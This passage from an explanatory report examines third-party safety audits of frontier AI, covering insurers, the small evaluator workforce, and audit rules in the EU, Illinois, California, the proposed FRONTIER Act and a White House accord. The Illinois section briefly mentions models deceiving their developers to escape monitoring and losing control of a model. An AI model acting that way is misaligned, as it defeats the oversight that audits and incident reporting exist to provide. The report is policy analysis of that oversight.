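Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a better reason than the developer to want an accurate audit. An insurer could pay for the audit, or charge less for systems that have passed one. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, while others offer special cover. The researchers want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, because businesses that know they are uninsured will have more reason to choose audited models.

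Insurance is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, and a disaster would cost society $100 billion. An annual audit that cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save society $500 million on average, but would save the insurer only $5 million. If the audit cost $10 million, the insurer would not pay for it. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurers to help most with ordinary risks in the use of AI, where losses are easier to estimate.

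### A few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimated that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. AISI was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Placing 20 evaluators permanently inside each of ten developers would take 200 people, a large part of the field.

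Evaluation organisations have generally relied on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR, which takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

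Developers still pay for some of the new work directly. In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture for the work because it was urgent, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Given what happened at Enron, readers of Faculty's findings would also want to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

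Money alone will not quickly produce more auditors. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI developers want to hire the same people and can offer them shares.

The work also requires an unusual range of skills. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list expertise in fields including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or it cannot audit that role. By this standard, a group of 20 people could hardly audit a whole frontier company, though it could examine one part well. Brundage and colleagues would let specialist groups work as subcontractors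 under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole result. Large accounting firms could provide staff and experience of managing big audits, and groups like Apollo could provide the technical knowledge.

Stricter independence rules will worsen the shortage at first, because they exclude some of the few people who can do the work. Looser rules would allow more audits sooner, but Gujarat had plenty of audits under its usual system, and more than a quarter of them falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit.

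## Laws and agreements that call for audits

By December 2026, Illinois was the only US state with a law that required frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and it gave them until 2028 to start. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. Most of the other laws require only disclosure. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they can decide how much outsiders check this information.

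The table compares seven sets of rules. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private auditor that a government has licensed or formally recognised.

| Rules and status | Who is covered | Standard | Who checks | What is published | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The Act, and the Code for its signatories | The developer; outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage the risk | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
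| Illinois SB 315; in force January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The law's duties, including the company's own framework | A private auditor that the developer chooses and pays | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | As in Illinois | The company's own framework | No compulsory audit | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
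| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed September 2026 | Auditors, not developers | State law; criteria for IVOs due in 2027 | Registered auditors and IVOs | A registry of auditors | The auditor can lose its registration |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended; in force January 2027 | As in Illinois | The company's own framework | No compulsory audit | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
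| FRONTIER Act; a bill, in House committees in September 2026 | Developers above set levels of compute, revenue and AI spending | The company's own framework and, for the largest, whether it is adequate | A private auditor and, for the largest, a licensed IVO | Summaries and redacted reports | Up to $1 million per day; emergency orders |
| White House accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | The company's internal controls | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing required | No penalty |

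Under the definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Neither would therefore require an auditor to examine a slow loss of expertise in a ministry.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws because its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, according to Mondaq's comparison of the laws. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not to the Illinois law.

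The Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it and reduce its risks. The Code of Practice also requires developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

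Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating a full evaluation for a slightly changed model would waste the time of a few hundred specialists, and a developer can't hire outside evaluators if none are available. But a developer that claims a new model is as safe as an old one relies largely on its own tests, which an outside evaluator would otherwise question. Developers that have not signed the Code can also try to show compliance in other ways.

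The European Commission's powers apply whether or not a company has signed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission appoints its own experts, it can avoid the main weakness of auditors hired by developers, which is that they depend on the developer for their job.

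### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires third-party safety audits of AI models and covers companies including Anthropic and OpenAI (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Its sponsor, state senator Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

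A pre-passage version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out each step of the audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the same main duties in the bill the legislature sent to the governor.

The developer first chooses an auditor that employs or contracts experts in frontier model safety. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor might still worry about losing next year's contract, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

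The developer must then give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. It can require the auditor to read the documents on site and forbid notes or copies. The bill does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that these are necessary too, but a reluctant developer could reply that "materials" does not cover interviews.

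Next, the auditor writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, with any material deviations and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- who took part in the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the information examined

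The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The bill gives them no clear right to demand the full report, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

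### What the Illinois auditor can check

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help novices make biological weapons. If the auditor finds that the developer released four models and tested only three, that is a material deviation, and the state's attorney general could sue the developer for breaking its own framework. But if the developer ran poor tests on all four, the auditor might have to report that it complied, because the law leaves the choice of tests mostly to the developer.

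The section of the law that the audit covers also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore ask whether the company's public claim about novices is misleading, given the weak tests behind it. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had honestly overestimated its tests would probably not be in violation. Even so, this part of the law comes closest to requiring an auditor to verify a safety claim rather than check a procedure.

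The bill calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but it is unclear what these are for frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, and it is voluntary. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Until there is an accepted standard, a short audit at the lowest assurance level might satisfy the law.

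The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that considered only the money might skip its first audit and pay the fine. Few large developers would want the publicity, and the law relies on that reluctance more than on the fine.

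The bill's rules for reporting incidents also have a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under that rule. The bill also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute that it does.

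### California's two tiers of auditors

California started with a disclosure law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. This approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may mean acting too late. Ziosi thinks California will need a stronger system of outside assessment.

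SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists SB 813 as chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

AB 1405 creates the basic tier. From 2029, it requires anyone in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's guide to the two laws, auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe its limitations, how well the company follows its internal safety standards, and how the company should fix any deficiencies.

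The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down work if any financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of that audit at the audited company. Developers can still choose and pay their auditors.

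SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, in which a registered auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. Once designated, an IVO reports every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. The state must also let developers reuse audits they commissioned for similar purposes, after a check for gaps. An Illinois audit could probably be reused this way.

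### When an audit reduces liability

A developer might pay for a voluntary audit under California's SB 813 because it could help in court. If someone sues the company over harm from an AI model, having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's guide, the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, but courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and the family of a patient who died sues the developer for $10 million. The court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Without an audit, the family has a 40% chance of winning, so the developer's expected loss is $4 million. If evidence of a thorough audit lowers that chance to 30%, the expected loss falls to $3 million, so the audit saves the developer an expected $1 million in this case alone.

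An audit that gave complete protection would be worth $4 million to the developer however careless the auditor was, so the developer would have a strong reason to choose the least demanding one. When the audit is only evidence, the family's lawyers can ask what the auditor examined, and a superficial audit should be less persuasive to the court. The lawyers might also use the report against the developer if it listed a fault that the developer never fixed.

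This is much less generous to developers than an earlier version that the bill's supporters considered. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes that version, which might have protected developers from liability in civil cases involving their certified models. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Scholl's objection that certificates would take remedies away from injured people applies strongly to the earlier version, but much less to the law California passed. That law still depends on judges and juries understanding how little some audits can show.

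On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings forward parts of the new system. The rules for becoming an IVO are now due by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's guide gives two dates for the registry of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier companies, have them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and require a government-verified "kill switch". The recommendations were also to cover whether companies should have to report any loss of control, which would close the gap that Illinois left.

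### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was still before House committees in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois audit, including most of the rules on fees and the contents of the report. But it gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents, and it gives the government unredacted copies of what developers publish in redacted form.

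This annual audit would apply to a developer that, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework.

The bill adds an assessment of whether the framework is good enough for any developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A licensed IVO would carry out this assessment continuously and report at least every six months. This responds to the objection that companies write their own standards. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate.

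Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would struggle to apply this standard because no current test for misalignment can distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, and that difference could decide the result. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, for an expected cost of $100 billion, but fail if it were 3%, for an expected cost of $300 billion.

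If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. The order would normally also cover versions that the developer made by modifying the model's weights, so the developer could not avoid it by training the model a little more.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would encourage small expert groups to examine dangerous models, but a careless IVO would pay no damages. Its main incentives to be careful would be that it could lose its licence and that the Secretary's department could order a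 new assessment to check its findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team test them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

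The National Law Review notes that the accord does not set standards for auditors, assign a federal agency to supervise them, or require companies to publish the results. A company could comply by hiring a sympathetic auditor for a week and keeping the findings private. Still, the agreement commits rivals to the same basic structure, and a board that has received a bad report in writing can't easily claim later that it did not know about the problems.

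The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo similar outside checks.

### Should an audit be able to block a release?

Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that a third party's tests show to be too dangerous. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to keep an aircraft out of service. Anthropic concentrated on transparency laws in 2025, when it was unclear how best to test for the risks. He argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, citing the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. A public agency or authorised private evaluators could do the testing. He would limit the power to four areas of risk and add safeguards against political favouritism. Favouritism is a concern because an official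 who can block one company's model can help its rivals.

A required test can become a formality if the tester has no power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this concern about a proposal for compulsory testing by the US agency CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could release a model if its tests ran past a deadline. If CAISI could test 12 models a year and developers released 30, up to 18 would reach the public without a completed test. The institute concludes that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

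Others want to require developers to get permission before releasing models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models before putting them on the market.

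A law that lets the government block a model and a law that requires permission before release lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would act if it determined that the risk was unacceptable, so a model with such results might well go on sale. If the developer first had to show that the model was safe, a model with the same results would stay off the market. Tests of many frontier models now give unclear results, so who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the quality of the audit.

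People who want a halt think it is too early even for licensing. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. On this view, audits are irrelevant because they can't make an unsafe system safe. An audit might find that a model is severely misaligned, but nobody knows how to repair such a model with confidence.

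This argument is stronger against treating an audit as a substitute for safety research than against audits themselves, since a government that ordered a halt would need inspectors to check that developers had stopped. Not all supporters of audits assume that audits will be enough. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He disagrees with supporters of a halt mainly about whether such measures are needed yet.

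### Voluntary checks, cost and competition

Supporters of lighter rules often agree that outside checks are useful, but doubt that legislators can specify them well. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly because the Act licenses private verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The foundation expects competing specialists to have more expertise and capacity than a government department.

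Opponents of detailed rules have a point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If a legislature had prescribed a particular set of biology questions in 2024, it would probably now be requiring companies to give an obsolete test. This is a reason for laws to let experts choose the tests while still requiring companies to be tested.

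The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, as it supposedly does in accounting, where a single fraud can destroy a firm. But reputation only works if customers learn about the auditor's mistakes, and under the White House accord they might never see a report.

Compulsory audits could also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue, but most small companies fall below the thresholds. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act would require to be audited has about $17 million of revenue a year. The same audit would cost it 6% of that revenue, but only 0.3% of the roughly $330 million it spends on AI, so it could afford the fee. Delay is a more serious burden, because a young company with one product loses more from a three-month wait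 than a company with ten.

The thresholds also exempt some risky developers. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, use it only internally and earn almost nothing. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to have an audit, even if nobody outside the company knew what the model could do.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*. The federal law can set a minimum and let states demand more, or set a single national rule and forbid states to add to it. The dispute is mostly about single national rules.

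The Trump administration recommended in March 2026 that Congress give the federal government authority over state AI rules, according to Tech Jack Solutions. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft offered the industry a compromise. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* reports that the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on AI development for three years but required audits twice a year for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

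Supporters of a single federal rule fear a patchwork of state laws, which Levi and colleagues describe as already emerging. If 20 states each required a separate annual audit costing $1 million, a developer would pay $20 million a year for 20 reports on the same models, and its safety staff would spend much of their time answering auditors' questions. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign attackers that state agencies lack.

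So far, though, the predicted patchwork of conflicting state laws has mostly not appeared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. Mondaq's comparison concludes that a developer could run one compliance programme for all three states. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and described the three laws as the beginning of "a de facto national framework". It would probably have been less welcoming if it had expected conflicting demands, although it may also have preferred the Illinois law to whatever another state might pass next.

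Opponents of pre-emption worry most that Congress could block state laws quickly and then take years to replace them. They also worry that the replacement could be weak. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the first compliance audits would be due a year after it became law, and the first IVO assessments a year after the government had licensed a verifier with room for new clients. Ziosi adds that the federal government can learn from California's experience, which would be harder if Congress blocked state laws early.

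The Illinois law offers a way to avoid duplicate audits without federal pre-emption. If a federal law requires similar incident reporting and outside audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, the state can recognise that law and let developers comply with it instead. A developer that then broke the federal requirements would also violate the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit might qualify because much of its wording is the same, but Illinois officials could object that it checks only the company's framework, not whether the company's public statements are true. The Illinois law also bars the state's cities from regulating frontier models.

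States also have some influence as customers. In March 2026, ten days after the administration's recommendation, Newsom ordered two California departments to propose certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest, but part of an intensifying contest with the federal government. Congress might find it harder to tell a state what to buy than to stop it from regulating. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.
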